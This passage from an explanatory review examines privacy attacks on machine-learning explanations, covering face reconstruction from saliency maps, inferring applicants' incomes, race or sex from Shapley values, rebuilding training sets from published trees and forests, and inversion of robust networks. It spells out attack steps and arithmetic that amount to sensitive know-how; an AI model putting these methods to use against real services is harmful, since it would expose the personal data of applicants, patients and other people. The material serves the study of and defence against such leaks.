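A reconstructed image can also reveal private details without identifying anyone. Jeong and colleagues trained classifiers to detect eight attributes in the reconstructed CelebA faces, including gender, a goatee, earrings and a hat. They measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attributes and false detections. The average was 0.77 when the attacker had explanations, but their defence reduced it to 0.30, close to what an attacker could achieve from the target model's prediction scores alone.

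The repeat study did not reproduce the original ranking of maps. LRP leaked least in the original study but most in the repeat, by a wide margin, on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. This is probably because LRP is a family of methods with different rules for dividing up the score. Under the simplest rule, in networks that use the common ReLU activation, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, which leaked most in the original study. Other rules remove more of the image, so both results could be right if the two groups used different rules. The order of the gradient and Grad-CAM isn't stable either, since the gradient was twice as useful to the attacker as Grad-CAM on ImageNet-100.

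Oksuz and colleagues conclude from their review that explanation methods cannot be ranked universally, and these two studies illustrate this. A company choosing a heatmap would do better to ask how directly pixel values enter the calculation than to rely on the method's name.

A company also cannot assume that good explanations are safe. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each Grad-CAM map overlapped with the face rather than the black mask. They found that the attack did better when the overlap was greater and when a map was close to the average map for its label. A map that highlights the background helps an attacker less, but it is useless to the driver who wants to dispute a rating.

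### When the service releases no map

The obvious precaution is to keep the maps private. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a second attack for services that return only scores. The attacker makes a substitute for the missing map:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the auxiliary photographs to do the same job as the target, such as recognising emotions.
2. Because the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, they can compute its Grad-CAM map for every auxiliary photograph.
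3. The attacker submits the same photographs to the target and trains a network to predict the surrogate's maps from the target's scores.
4. The attacker trains the image network as before, but with the predicted maps in place of real ones.

Step 3 trains P, the network that predicts maps, by minimising Σ (P(f(x)) − e′(x))², where e′(x) is the surrogate's map. When the attacker later steals somebody's scores, P predicts a map from them and the image network reconstructs the face. This raised attack accuracy to as much as 2.15 times the baseline.

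The attacker calculates the predicted map from the scores alone, so, unlike a real map, it can't contain any information about the photograph that the scores don't. The attacker therefore can't have recovered the explanation that the service withheld. The improvement must come from better use of the scores, presumably because learning to predict the maps directs the network towards the parts of the face that matter for the label. So the scores leak more than the simpler baseline indicated.

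A further comparison fits this reading. Zhao and colleagues gave the image network the surrogate's actual map of the private photograph, which a real attacker could not compute without the photograph. That map worked better than the predicted one, and the target's own map worked better still.

Withholding maps is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit depends on what else the service returns. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack with predicted maps as only slightly weaker than the attack with real ones. That is plausible for CelebA, where the model returns 1,000 scores and a real map improved accuracy by at most 2.4 times. It is hard to reconcile with the results on the emotion task, where the service returns six scores and a real map improved accuracy by up to 33 times, far more than predicted maps did on any task. Deleting the maps would protect the haulage company's drivers much more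 than it would protect the users of a face-recognition service.

A service that returned only the winning label would restrict this attack further. The image network would have only one possible input per label, so it could produce only one picture per label. For an emotion model, that would be an average happy face or an average sad one.

Jeong and colleagues regard the second attack as a form of model extraction and argue that owners should make their models harder to copy. But the attacker can train this surrogate on their own labelled photographs, without copying the target's answers. In that case, limits on copying would not affect step 1, although distorting the target's scores would still interfere with step 3.

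### How far the results apply

The target models had only two to four convolutional layers. Zhao and colleagues chose small models because deeper networks produce coarser Grad-CAM maps. A standard ResNet, for example, reduces a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to a 7 × 7 map. An attacker would then have 49 numbers instead of 256, and would presumably recover less. Gradient maps don't shrink as networks get deeper.

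The attacker's auxiliary photographs were also unusually good. The researchers split each dataset by image, and a model that identifies people can only be tested on people it was trained to recognize, so on the identification tasks the attacker's half must have included other photographs of the same people. A real attacker would rarely have those, so both groups also tried training the attack on FaceScrub's celebrity photographs and using it against a CelebA model. Zhao and colleagues found the attack weaker but still better than the baseline. Jeong and colleagues removed everyone who appeared in both sets, and accuracy barely fell, from 21.5% to 20.9% with LRP and from 10.0% to 9.7% with the gradient. So the attack doesn't depend on having other photographs of the victim, but it does need similar pictures, and close-up photographs of celebrities are easy to find.

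All these experiments concern query records, so their results should not be applied to training records. Zhang and colleagues argued that more accurate models are more vulnerable to inversion, but Zhao and colleagues found that the target model's accuracy made no difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the different goals of the attacks. Success in recovering a typical likeness of a person in the training data depends on how well the model has learned that person. An attacker with a stolen heatmap is instead trying to rebuild the one photograph behind it, and the heatmap depends on that photograph even if the model's answer was wrong.

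The experiments also do not vary how opaque the model itself is. They compare an outsider's attacks with and without a heatmap, so they are evidence about released or stolen explanations, not about whether owners who understand their models are safer. They also do not fully separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the larger attack network it requires, which is a general difficulty in this field.

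Few researchers have followed up the attack. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of 57 studies, lists only the 2021 paper for rebuilding images from saliency maps. Oksuz and colleagues, who checked the literature up to August 2026, found no other image inversion study among the 25 attacks they cover. The main independent confirmation is the replication by Jeong and colleagues, which used the same sort of small network.

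Attacks that use only the model's scores have improved. Fang and colleagues describe one that enlarges the auxiliary data with adversarial examples, and another that corrects for differences between the auxiliary and private images. An attacker could probably combine such methods with a stolen heatmap, or replace the image network with a modern image generator. A generator would produce sharper faces, but it might also add details that are in neither the scores nor the heatmap. Neither review lists an attack on the heatmaps of medical scans, so the size of the risk to hospitals is still unknown.

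## Can a person's data be worked out from feature contributions?

The explanation of a loan decision is usually a short list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much each feature contributed to the decision. For example, a rejected applicant's income might have contributed +0.05. The list doesn't include the applicant's answers on the application form, but if the model is simple enough, anyone who sees the list can calculate the applicant's income from the +0.05.

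### Calculating a Shapley value

The calculation compares the applicant with a reference record, such as another borrower's. For any set S of features, let x_S be a mixed record that takes the features in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference record. If there are n features and f is the model, the Shapley value of feature i is

s_i = (1/n) · Σ [f(x_S with i added) − f(x_S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

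The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The difference in brackets is the change in the score when feature i switches from the reference value to the applicant's. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S, so dividing by it gives each set size equal weight.

Suppose a model uses only income and debts. It scores the reference borrower at 0.60 and the applicant at 0.40. A mixed record with the applicant's income and the reference debts scores 0.65, and one with the reference income and the applicant's debts scores 0.30. Switching to the applicant's income therefore adds 0.05 with the reference debts and 0.10 with the applicant's debts. The Shapley value of income is the average of these, 0.075. For debts it is the average of −0.30 and −0.25, or −0.275. The two values add up to −0.20, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference borrower's.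 Services often repeat this for several reference records and average the results.

### From a contribution back to an income

In a linear model, switching one feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. If β_i is the weight of feature i, the change is always β_i times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Averaging over many reference records gives

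s_i = β_i · (x_i − average of feature i)

Mixed records combine values from different people as if the features were independent. Some versions of the method instead fill the gaps with values that are likely given the applicant's other features. For those versions, the formula holds only if the features are independent.

Suppose a linear scorecard gives 0.02 points per £1,000 of income, the average income is £50,000, and a stolen decision letter shows a contribution of 0.4 for income. Dividing 0.4 by 0.02 gives 20, so the applicant earns £20,000 more than average, or £70,000.

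An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can learn both by submitting two applications. If a stated income of £40,000 gets a contribution of −0.2 and one of £60,000 gets +0.2, the weight must be 0.02 per £1,000 and the average £50,000.

Errors in the published values make the calculated income less accurate when the weight is small. If the service rounds contributions to the nearest 0.1, the income calculated in this example could be off by up to £2,500 either way. With a weight of 0.001, it could be off by up to £50,000.

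Interactions between features are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the score depends on income in thousands of pounds multiplied by years in the current job, with a weight of 0.002, and the reference borrower earns £50,000 and has five years in the job. An applicant with £70,000 and 15 years gets an income contribution of 0.4, but so does one with £90,000 and five years. Their contributions for years in the job differ, at 1.2 for the first and 0 for the second. Interactions therefore stop an attacker who works on one feature at a time, but an attacker who uses all the contributions together may still be able to work out the data.

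Some models also lose information outright. If a decision tree treats all incomes above £60,000 alike, the income contribution can't distinguish £70,000 from £90,000.

### Attacking another customer's report

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested how well such an attack works on models much more complicated than a scorecard. The method is much like the heatmap attack by Zhao and colleagues. The attacker submits auxiliary records to the service, trains a small neural network to predict each record from its Shapley values, and feeds the network the values from another customer's explanation report. The report might come from social media, or from a company that sends explanations to an outside firm for analysis. Some reports also print the customer's data next to the Shapley values, as IBM's demonstration did, which makes an attack unnecessary.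 Luo and colleagues considered only reports without the data.

The researchers tested Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM's AI Explainability 360, a software package that they ran on their own machine. They trained their own models instead of attacking those of real customers, and deployed them on the Google and Microsoft services. The models were neural networks, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support-vector machines with a curved decision boundary. They were trained on six public datasets, on subjects such as income, credit-card payments and hospital readmission. In each dataset, 60% of the records were used to train the model, 20% were given to the attacker, and the remaining 20% were the victims.

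With only 100 queries, the attacker's estimates were off by about 10% of each feature's range on average. In one test, on US census data with a neural network on Google's service, the error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than six years for ages between 17 and 90. Drawing values at random from the auxiliary data gave an error of 0.193. The attack also did better than always guessing the median, a stronger baseline than a random draw, because the median's error must be at least half the random draw's, or 0.097 here. Luo and colleagues did not compare the attack with an attacker who had the customer's prediction but no explanation.

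The paper's original version included a theorem to motivate the attack. Luo and colleagues removed it from the revised version because the proof contained an error, and instead report that no two records in their data had the same list of Shapley values. This is enough for the attack to work on such data, but it doesn't guarantee that a list identifies a record in other datasets.

### An attack without auxiliary data

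A second version of the attack needs no auxiliary records. The attacker submits random records instead and estimates one feature at a time. To estimate the victim's income, for example, the attacker finds at least 30 random records whose income contributions are close to the victim's, then averages their incomes. If those incomes cover more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker does not estimate that feature.

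Luo and colleagues define the *success rate* as the share of features for which the attacker produces an estimate, however wrong. With 100 queries, the success rate ranged from 28% to 95% depending on the model and data, and the average error on the estimated features was about 14% of a feature's range. The table shows the success rates after 1,000 queries for data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign.

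| Model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Support-vector machine | 47% | 46% | 65% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 34% | 34% | 60% |
| Random forest | 41% | 42% | 49% |

Both versions of the attack generally did worse on the two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. Luo and colleagues attribute this to these models' complicated decision boundaries, whereas neural networks respond more smoothly to changes in the input. The second version is affected most when the response is not smooth, because it relies on a nearly linear relation between each feature and its contribution.

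More queries helped only a little. On the credit-card data, raising the number of queries from 100 to 1,600 reduced the error against the neural network by 0.03 for the first version and 0.05 for the second. An attacker therefore has little reason to send the long series of queries that a monitoring system would detect.

### Which features leak, and how much does noise help?

Features that matter more to the model generally leak more. Luo and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which three of the 12 features determined the label and the rest were noise. The attacker's error was between 0.04 and 0.06 for those three and between 0.12 and 0.13 for the others. Real data followed this pattern less closely. In the hospital data, the feature most strongly correlated with the model's output had an error of 0.124, while one with a much weaker correlation had an error of 0.064.

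This pattern is awkward for a bank because the features a rejected applicant most needs to hear about are the ones their explanation is most likely to expose.

Computing exact Shapley values takes a number of model evaluations that doubles with every added feature, so services approximate them. Google's service, for example, sampled at most 50 orders in which to switch the features. The resulting error acts as noise, and Luo and colleagues work out how much information about a feature remains:

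I(x_i; s_i) = ½ log₂(σ_s² / σ_ε²)

Here σ_s² is the variance of the contribution across customers and σ_ε² is the variance of the sampling error. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has one of 0.05, the ratio of the variances is 16 and the result is 2 bits, roughly enough to tell which income quartile a customer is in. The formula assumes that the contributions and the error both follow bell curves. The information reaches zero only when the contributions are entirely noise and therefore explain nothing.

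The noise from sampling gave little protection. For boosted trees trained on the credit-card data, the second attack produced estimates for 47% of the features when the sampling error was up to a fifth of the contributions' range, and for 48% when there was no sampling error. Rounding didn't stop the first attack either. Even if a service rounds each feature's contribution to one of only five values, a report on 14 features can take about six billion forms, so it can still be unique to one customer.

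### Exact recovery from a linear model

Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics LIME and Shapley Values*, proved that the calculation in the income example works for linear regression in general. If the service returns exact Shapley values and the attacker has at least one more auxiliary record than there are features, a linear attack model recovers every feature without error. The proof assumes that no weight is zero. A feature that the model ignores always gets a contribution of zero, so its value can't be worked out from its contribution.

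An example illustrates the result with ten invented records of four features each, five for the attacker and five for the victims. The error was 0.00 when both the target and the attack model were linear. It was 0.54 when the target was a decision tree, and 1.00 when the target was linear but the attacker used a decision tree to reverse it. With so few records, only the 0.00 result is very informative, but the example shows that even a fully exposed model can look safe if the researcher tests the wrong attack.

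Toma and Kikuchi ran the attack on three public datasets, adding linear regression to the four kinds of model that Luo and colleagues used. The attack did better than random guessing against all five, and linear regression was the most vulnerable. Even there, the attack did not recover the data perfectly, especially when the attacker had few auxiliary records. They attributed this to the service's approximate Shapley values. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a linear model each feature's contribution is the same whatever order the features are switched in, so sampling the orders adds no error. The reference records may have varied, or the attack's neural network may not have learned the relation well enough from 100 examples.

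The two groups disagree about LIME, whose explanations are the weights of a simple local formula. In the census test by Luo and colleagues, LIME's explanations barely helped the attacker, whose error was 0.188, against 0.193 for random draws. Toma and Kikuchi found that LIME exposed features in every kind of model, though less than Shapley values did on average. In an earlier paper by Toma, *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, which of the two exposed more depended on the amount of auxiliary data. With 100 auxiliary records, the attacker got 65% of the features right from Shapley values and 62% from LIME. With 1,600, the figures were 77% and 83%.

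The earlier paper did not include linear regression, which could explain why attacks using LIME worked better there than attacks using Shapley values. A linear model treats income the same way for everyone, so LIME's weights should be about the same for every applicant and reveal little about any one of them. A Shapley value reveals more because it multiplies the weight by how far the applicant's income is from the average, which is private information.

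### Inferring race or sex

Sometimes the attacker wants only one hidden attribute. If it has two possible values, the sign of its contribution may be enough to reveal it. Suppose a linear model codes women as 1 and men as 0, and the average is 0.6. Women are then 0.4 above the average and men 0.6 below it, so the attribute's contribution has opposite signs for the two groups.

In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tried to infer race and sex from the explanations of neural networks. They used four public datasets: US census records, credit-card customers, law students, and defendants in Florida whom the COMPAS system had scored for risk of reoffending. They tested four explanation methods, one of which approximates Shapley values. The attacker had auxiliary records that included race and sex, obtained explanations for those records, and trained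 a classifier to predict race or sex from the explanations.

They ran the attack on models that received race and sex as inputs and on models that did not. They report the F1 score, which Jeong and colleagues also used for facial attributes. The table averages their published scores over the four explanation methods. The prediction-only scores come from an earlier attack by Aalmoes and colleagues that used the same experimental set-up.

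| Attribute | Given to the model? | All datasets, explanation | All datasets, prediction only | COMPAS, explanation | COMPAS, prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Race | No | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Sex | Yes | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Sex | No | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When the model used the attribute, the explanation clearly leaked more about it than the prediction did. A COMPAS explanation revealed a defendant's race almost perfectly. The contribution of race alone revealed it nearly as well as the whole explanation did, with an average F1 score of 0.90 across the datasets.

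When the model did not use the attribute, the explanation gave the attacker no advantage on average. Duddu and Boutet's figures don't support their conclusion that explanations leak more than predictions in this case too. A model without access to race can still leak it through correlated attributes, such as neighbourhood, but the prediction seems to leak about as much as the explanation does. This fits an observation in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the success of attribute inference depends partly on how strongly the hidden attribute influences the model's output.

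Some of the high scores also reflect the make-up of the data. About 60% of the people in the credit-card dataset are women. An attacker who labelled everyone a woman would be right 60% of the time and miss no women, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. None of the attacks that used explanations to infer sex scored above 0.75 on this dataset. In nearly all of them, only about 60% of the people labelled as women were women, so the attacks may have learned little more than which sex was more common.

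Duddu and Boutet argue that the attacks use information that the models memorised, because race and sex had very low correlations with the other attributes. That can't be right for a model that never received the attribute, because its explanation depends only on the model and the person's other attributes. In this scenario the attacker submits the record, so they already have those other attributes and could try to infer race or sex from them directly. The full census dataset, for example, has a column for family relationship with entries such as "Husband" and "Wife". The explanation is a more serious threat when it reaches someone who has never seen the record.

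### People who were never in the training data

These attacks don't need the victim's record to have been in the training data. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on the 20% of records they had kept out of training, and Duddu and Boutet also attacked records that weren't used to train the target model.

A feature contribution can reveal an applicant's data even if the model was not trained on any data. If the bank's staff had chosen the scorecard's weights by hand, without looking at any past borrowers, a contribution of 0.4 would still reveal an income of £70,000, because the service computes the contribution from the applicant's own form.

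Measures that stop a model from memorising its training data can make these attacks easier. Luo and colleagues tried *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it relies less on individual examples. Their attacks became more accurate, apparently because dropout made the model's responses smoother and so easier to reverse. Only an extreme dropout setting, which left the model poorly trained, reduced the number of features the second attack could estimate.

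Training a model with differential privacy gives a privacy guarantee to the past borrowers whose data it was trained on. Oksuz and colleagues note that this guarantee still holds when the service computes explanations from the model, but does not cover a new applicant. To give the applicant the same guarantee, the bank would have to make the explanations for any two applicants almost indistinguishable, and Luo and colleagues point out that such explanations would be useless. Oksuz and colleagues call for a formal definition of privacy that covers the record being explained.

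A more recent paper does use Shapley values to look for training records. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes five attacks on the explanations of a model that forecasts a home's energy use from its appliances. One of them assumes that when the model has memorised a training record, a few features dominate the explanation. The attacker converts the contributions into shares p_i that add up to 1, then computes their entropy:

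H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If four appliances contribute equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one contributes 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the attacker flags the record as memorised or unusual. It is hard to tell which, though. A home with an electric sauna could have low entropy because the sauna uses most of the power, even if the model was never trained on that home's data.

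## Are readable models easier to invert than opaque ones?

A bank could replace its neural network with a small decision tree and publish the whole tree so that applicants can check how it decides. Applicants would no longer need a separate explanation, such as a heatmap or Shapley values, but every outsider would have white-box access. Testing whether the tree leaks more because people can understand it therefore requires comparing it with an opaque model to which the attacker has the same access.

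### What a published tree reveals

Fredrikson and colleagues used the counts in a tree to infer one hidden answer per person. The same counts also restrict what the whole training set could have looked like. Suppose the bank trained its tree on 100 past borrowers and knew four yes/no facts about each: whether they owned a home, had a job, had missed a payment and owed more than £10,000. With invented numbers, the published tree might look like this:

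| Path | Decision | Past borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | Approve | 70 |
| Missed payment, debts up to £10,000 | Approve | 10 |
| Missed payment, debts above £10,000 | Decline | 20 |

Anyone who reads the tree learns that 20 borrowers had missed a payment and owed more than £10,000, but learns nothing about their homes or jobs, because the tree never tests those attributes.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, measure such a leak by the share of the attacker's uncertainty that remains:

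remaining uncertainty = Σ C_j · log₂(m_j) / (n · Σ log₂(v_k))

Here C_j is the number of people on path j, m_j is the number of different records that would follow that path, n is the size of the training set, and v_k is the number of values that attribute k can take. Each unknown yes/no fact counts as one bit, so the attacker starts with 400 bits of uncertainty about the bank's 100 borrowers. The tree leaves three unknown facts for each of 70 people and two for each of the other 30, which makes 270 bits, or 67.5% of the original uncertainty. The formula treats all records that fit a path as equally likely, but an attacker who knew that most borrowers have jobs would start with less uncertainty.

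These models leak more about some people than others, because a longer path through the model reveals more of a person's attributes. Ferry and colleagues measured this on US census data and the COMPAS records for rule lists, which are series of if-then rules applied in order. With a list of up to ten rules for the census data, more than 95% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people remained, compared with less than 60% for the most exposed. A rule list also reveals slightly more than a tree of similar size, because anyone who reached the third rule must have failed to match the first two.

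### Rebuilding a training set from a forest

A *random forest* combines the outputs of many decision trees, which usually test different attributes. A second tree might show that 45 of the bank's borrowers owned homes, but not which of the 20 declined borrowers did. A third tree that tests both home ownership and missed payments would narrow the possibilities. With enough trees, very few datasets fit all the counts.

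Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, gave this problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The attack needs the forest's tests and counts, which the popular library scikit-learn stores by default. The researchers trained forests on random samples of 100 people from the COMPAS data, the census data and a set of Taiwanese credit-card records, with 15 to 22 yes/no attributes per person. They matched each reconstructed record to a real one and counted the attributes that differed.

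When every tree was trained on data from all 100 people, the solver reconstructed the whole training set without error from the deepest forests. For forests of 100 trees with no depth limit, this took between about 100 and 200 seconds on average.

Developers usually train each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, so one person may appear three times in one tree and not at all in another. Because of this practice, called bagging, the attacker can't tell how many different people a count of 20 refers to. The attack still recovered about 90–95% of the data. However, *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guesses about the same kind of data get 74–79% of the attributes right.

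Training sets of 100 people are also small. Ferry and colleagues found that the error stayed very low on much larger sets, and that the attack's running time grew at most roughly with the square of the number of records. At that rate, an attack that takes two minutes for 100 borrowers could take almost four years for 100,000 on the same computers. For numerical attributes such as income, the attacker gets only a range, for example between £30,000 and £34,000, because the trees test only whether a value is above or below a threshold.

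A person can follow one small tree but not 100 deep ones, so the forest is an opaque model. The reconstruction error fell as the forests got deeper and had more trees, up to a limit when bagging was used. Within this family of models, the less readable ones therefore leaked more. The attack uses the stored counts and the overlap between trees. A bank could delete the counts from a small tree without making it harder to follow, and Ferry and colleagues leave attacks that don't need the counts to future work. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, adds that the risk grows when an owner releases several models trained on the same data.

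Gorgé and colleagues tested the attack on forests whose owners had added random noise to the counts to satisfy differential privacy. Under this guarantee, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more noise. For COMPAS forests with ten trees and five levels, the attack got 7% of the attributes wrong at ε = 5, 16% at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 0.1, compared with 21% for random guessing.

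According to the paper's abstract, the only forests that fully resisted the attack were no better at predicting than a model that always gives the same answer. But its detailed results include some forests, with one tree or 30 trees, that resisted the attack and still had some predictive value. The comparison with random guessing may also overstate the leak about individuals, because an attacker can beat a random guess just by learning how common each attribute is, which differential privacy doesn't try to hide.

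### A readable copy of an opaque model

Some owners keep an opaque model private and publish a readable surrogate to explain it. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the surrogate remains exposed after release, since an owner can't limit queries to a model that people have already downloaded.

In *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers*, Naretto and Monreale (2022) found that tree-based surrogates made membership inference more successful. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) trained random forests and neural networks on census records, bank customers' records and artificial data. They used TREPAN to build a decision tree that imitates each model, then ran three membership inference attacks on both the model and the tree.

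The table gives results for an attack that uses the model's scores and a slightly distorted dataset similar to the training data. Recall is the share of training records that the attack identifies, and precision is the share of its identifications that are correct.

| Data | Opaque model | Recall, opaque model | Recall, readable surrogate | Precision, opaque model | Precision, readable surrogate |
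|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Random forest | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Census | Neural network | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Artificial | Random forest | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Artificial | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Bank | Random forest | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bank | Neural network | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Recall was higher for the readable surrogate in all six cases. In the case with the largest increase, recall nearly tripled, but precision fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

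Naretto and colleagues rely mainly on recall, which is a weak measure by itself because an attacker who labels every record a training record has a recall of 1.00 and has learned nothing. The census results look suspicious for this reason. Across all the attacks on the models and their surrogates, precision was nearly always between 0.77 and 0.82, while recall ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Largely random guessing would produce this pattern if about 80% of the tested records came from the training set. So the experiments give some reason to worry about readable surrogates, but they don't establish how much more these surrogates leak.

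Even if the surrogates leak more, readability may not be the cause. TREPAN fits its tree to the original training records plus some extra ones, so the training records shape a second model that the owner then publishes. Naretto and colleagues also tested LORE, which explains a single decision with a small tree trained on artificial records that resemble that case. These trees are readable too, but overall they exposed the training data no more than the opaque models did. The comparison isn't exact, because each LORE tree covers only a small part of the opaque model's behaviour. Still, an owner who wants to publish a surrogate would be wise to train it on artificial records.

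### The same explanations for trees, forests and networks

Researchers can also test the model's effect by keeping the type of explanation fixed and changing the model. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* with decision trees, forests of 100 trees and small neural networks, using census and heart disease data. Their experiments cover seven kinds of explanation, including SHAP and DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations. They do not cover LIME, although the abstract lists it among the methods compared.

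The model mattered most for *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plots. An ICE plot has one line for each person in the training data, showing how the model's score for them would change if one feature took other values. Suppose a patient's score is 0.37. Their line in the age plot must pass through 0.37 at their real age, and their line in the blood pressure plot must pass through 0.37 at their real blood pressure. The attacker looks for the score that all of the patient's lines share, then reads off the real values. This works only if that score occurs just once on each line.

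The attack recovered a large share of the neural networks' training records, few of the forests' and none of the trees'. The software's default settings let a tree grow until every path ends in training records with the same label, so the tree returns only 0 or 1. Many values on a line then get the same score, so the attacker can't tell which one is real.

These trees resisted inversion because their outputs were coarse. A readable scorecard that returned a precise score would not have this protection. The trees would also lose it if the bank published them with their counts, because an attacker could then follow the paths directly. A tree grown to its full size may have too many branches to follow easily.

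For other explanations, the choice of model made less difference. SHAP software can draw a plot with a point for every training record, showing one feature's value and its contribution to the prediction. An attacker who knows a person's data can compute that person's Shapley values and check whether they appear in the plots for all the features. This check was very accurate for all three kinds of model. Müssener and colleagues set DiCE to choose its counterfactuals from the training data, so every answer disclosed somebody's record, whatever the model.

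### Why better predictions can leak more

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion are linked. A highly predictive model captures a strong relation between features and labels, and an attacker can use that relation to infer features from labels.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let h be a hidden feature, such as home ownership, and y the model's decision. Then

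log P(h | y) = log P(h) + [log P(y | h) − log P(y)]

The left side measures the probability the attacker gives to h after seeing the decision. The first term on the right is what the attacker believed beforehand, and the bracket measures how much knowing h helps to predict the decision. Averaged over real borrowers, the bracket is larger for a model that uses h better, so the attacker gives more probability to the true value.

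Suppose half of all loan applicants own their homes. If a model approves owners and non-owners at the same rate, an attacker who learns that someone got a loan still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether that person owns a home. If it approves 90% of owners and 30% of non-owners, 75% of approved applicants are owners, so guessing that an approved applicant is an owner will be right that often.

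This argument concerns how much one hidden feature contributes to the prediction, not the model's overall accuracy. If the bank made its model more accurate by adding a feature unrelated to home ownership, the attacker might not learn anything more about who owns a home. The link also may not hold for an attacker who has an explanation of the record they want. Zhao and colleagues found that the target model's accuracy made no difference to their heatmap attack.

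The argument applies equally to readable and opaque models. If a scorecard and a neural network gave each applicant the same score as each other, their scores would reveal the same amount. If the bank had to accept a less predictive model to get a readable one, this kind of leak would shrink.

### Networks whose gradients look like faces

Neural networks can differ in how closely their behaviour matches what people see. Suppose a face recogniser relies on two clues, the shape of a person's eyebrows and a faint texture in the photograph. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the eyebrows change the pixels by 0.30 and the texture by 0.01. Both clues may help the recogniser identify the person, but people can see only the eyebrows.

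In *adversarial training*, developers slightly alter each training photograph in whatever way most confuses the network, then train the network on the altered version. If they can change each pixel by up to 0.03, they can erase or reverse the texture but barely affect the eyebrows. The texture stops being a reliable clue, so the network learns to depend on the eyebrows.

Training a network to resist small changes to its input also changes its gradients. An ordinary network's gradient for an image mixes visible features with faint patterns and tends to look like noise. After this training, the gradients concentrate on features such as eyebrows, so they look more like parts of a face. An attacker who adjusts an image to follow those gradients is more likely to produce something a person would recognise.

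Such gradients also produce clearer saliency maps, so this is the closest that research on neural networks comes to directly linking intelligibility to inversion. But a clear map doesn't make the network readable, because the owner's staff could see that the eyebrows mattered without being able to follow how millions of parameters turned them into a name.

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain that an attacker's image generator can produce only realistic images, so the attack discards any part of the gradient that would add noise. According to Smith and colleagues, who summarise this work, inversion succeeds more often when more of the gradient points towards realistic images. They also cite Srinivas and colleagues (2023), who tie recognisable gradients to robustness, meaning resistance to small changes. Peng's and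 Srinivas's groups measure slightly different things, so Smith and colleagues treat the connection as a possibility to test.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) studied three defences against inversion and found that models that leaked less were also easier to fool with small changes to the input. The changes had to be very small because those of the standard size fooled every model every time. Smith and colleagues describe a further experiment in which deliberately training models to rely on faint patterns reduced the success of inversion. This suggests that the kind of feature a model uses is a cause of the leak and doesn't merely accompany it.

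Several other defences seemed to break the pattern, since they reportedly gave strong privacy without making the model much easier to fool. Smith and colleagues tested whether this apparent privacy only reflected a weakness in the usual attack. They trained models in 13 ways, nine of them defences, and attacked each with PPA. They then changed the function that PPA minimises and made the attack's steps ten times larger, without changing the generator or the target models.

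On recognisers trained on FaceScrub photographs, adapting the attack raised its accuracy from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS, a defence that shrinks the gradients the attack depends on. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 87.3% against another defence, Trap-MID, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against the undefended model. Across two sets of photographs, 25 of 26 models of this type leaked more under the adapted attacks. Much of the apparent privacy had come from using an attack that was poorly suited to the defence.

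The results also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructed faces. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same images. The second classifier may be better at detecting visible likenesses, but it may also favour the features that an adversarially trained target tends to reveal. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as ground truth, and human viewers would be needed to determine which is more accurate.

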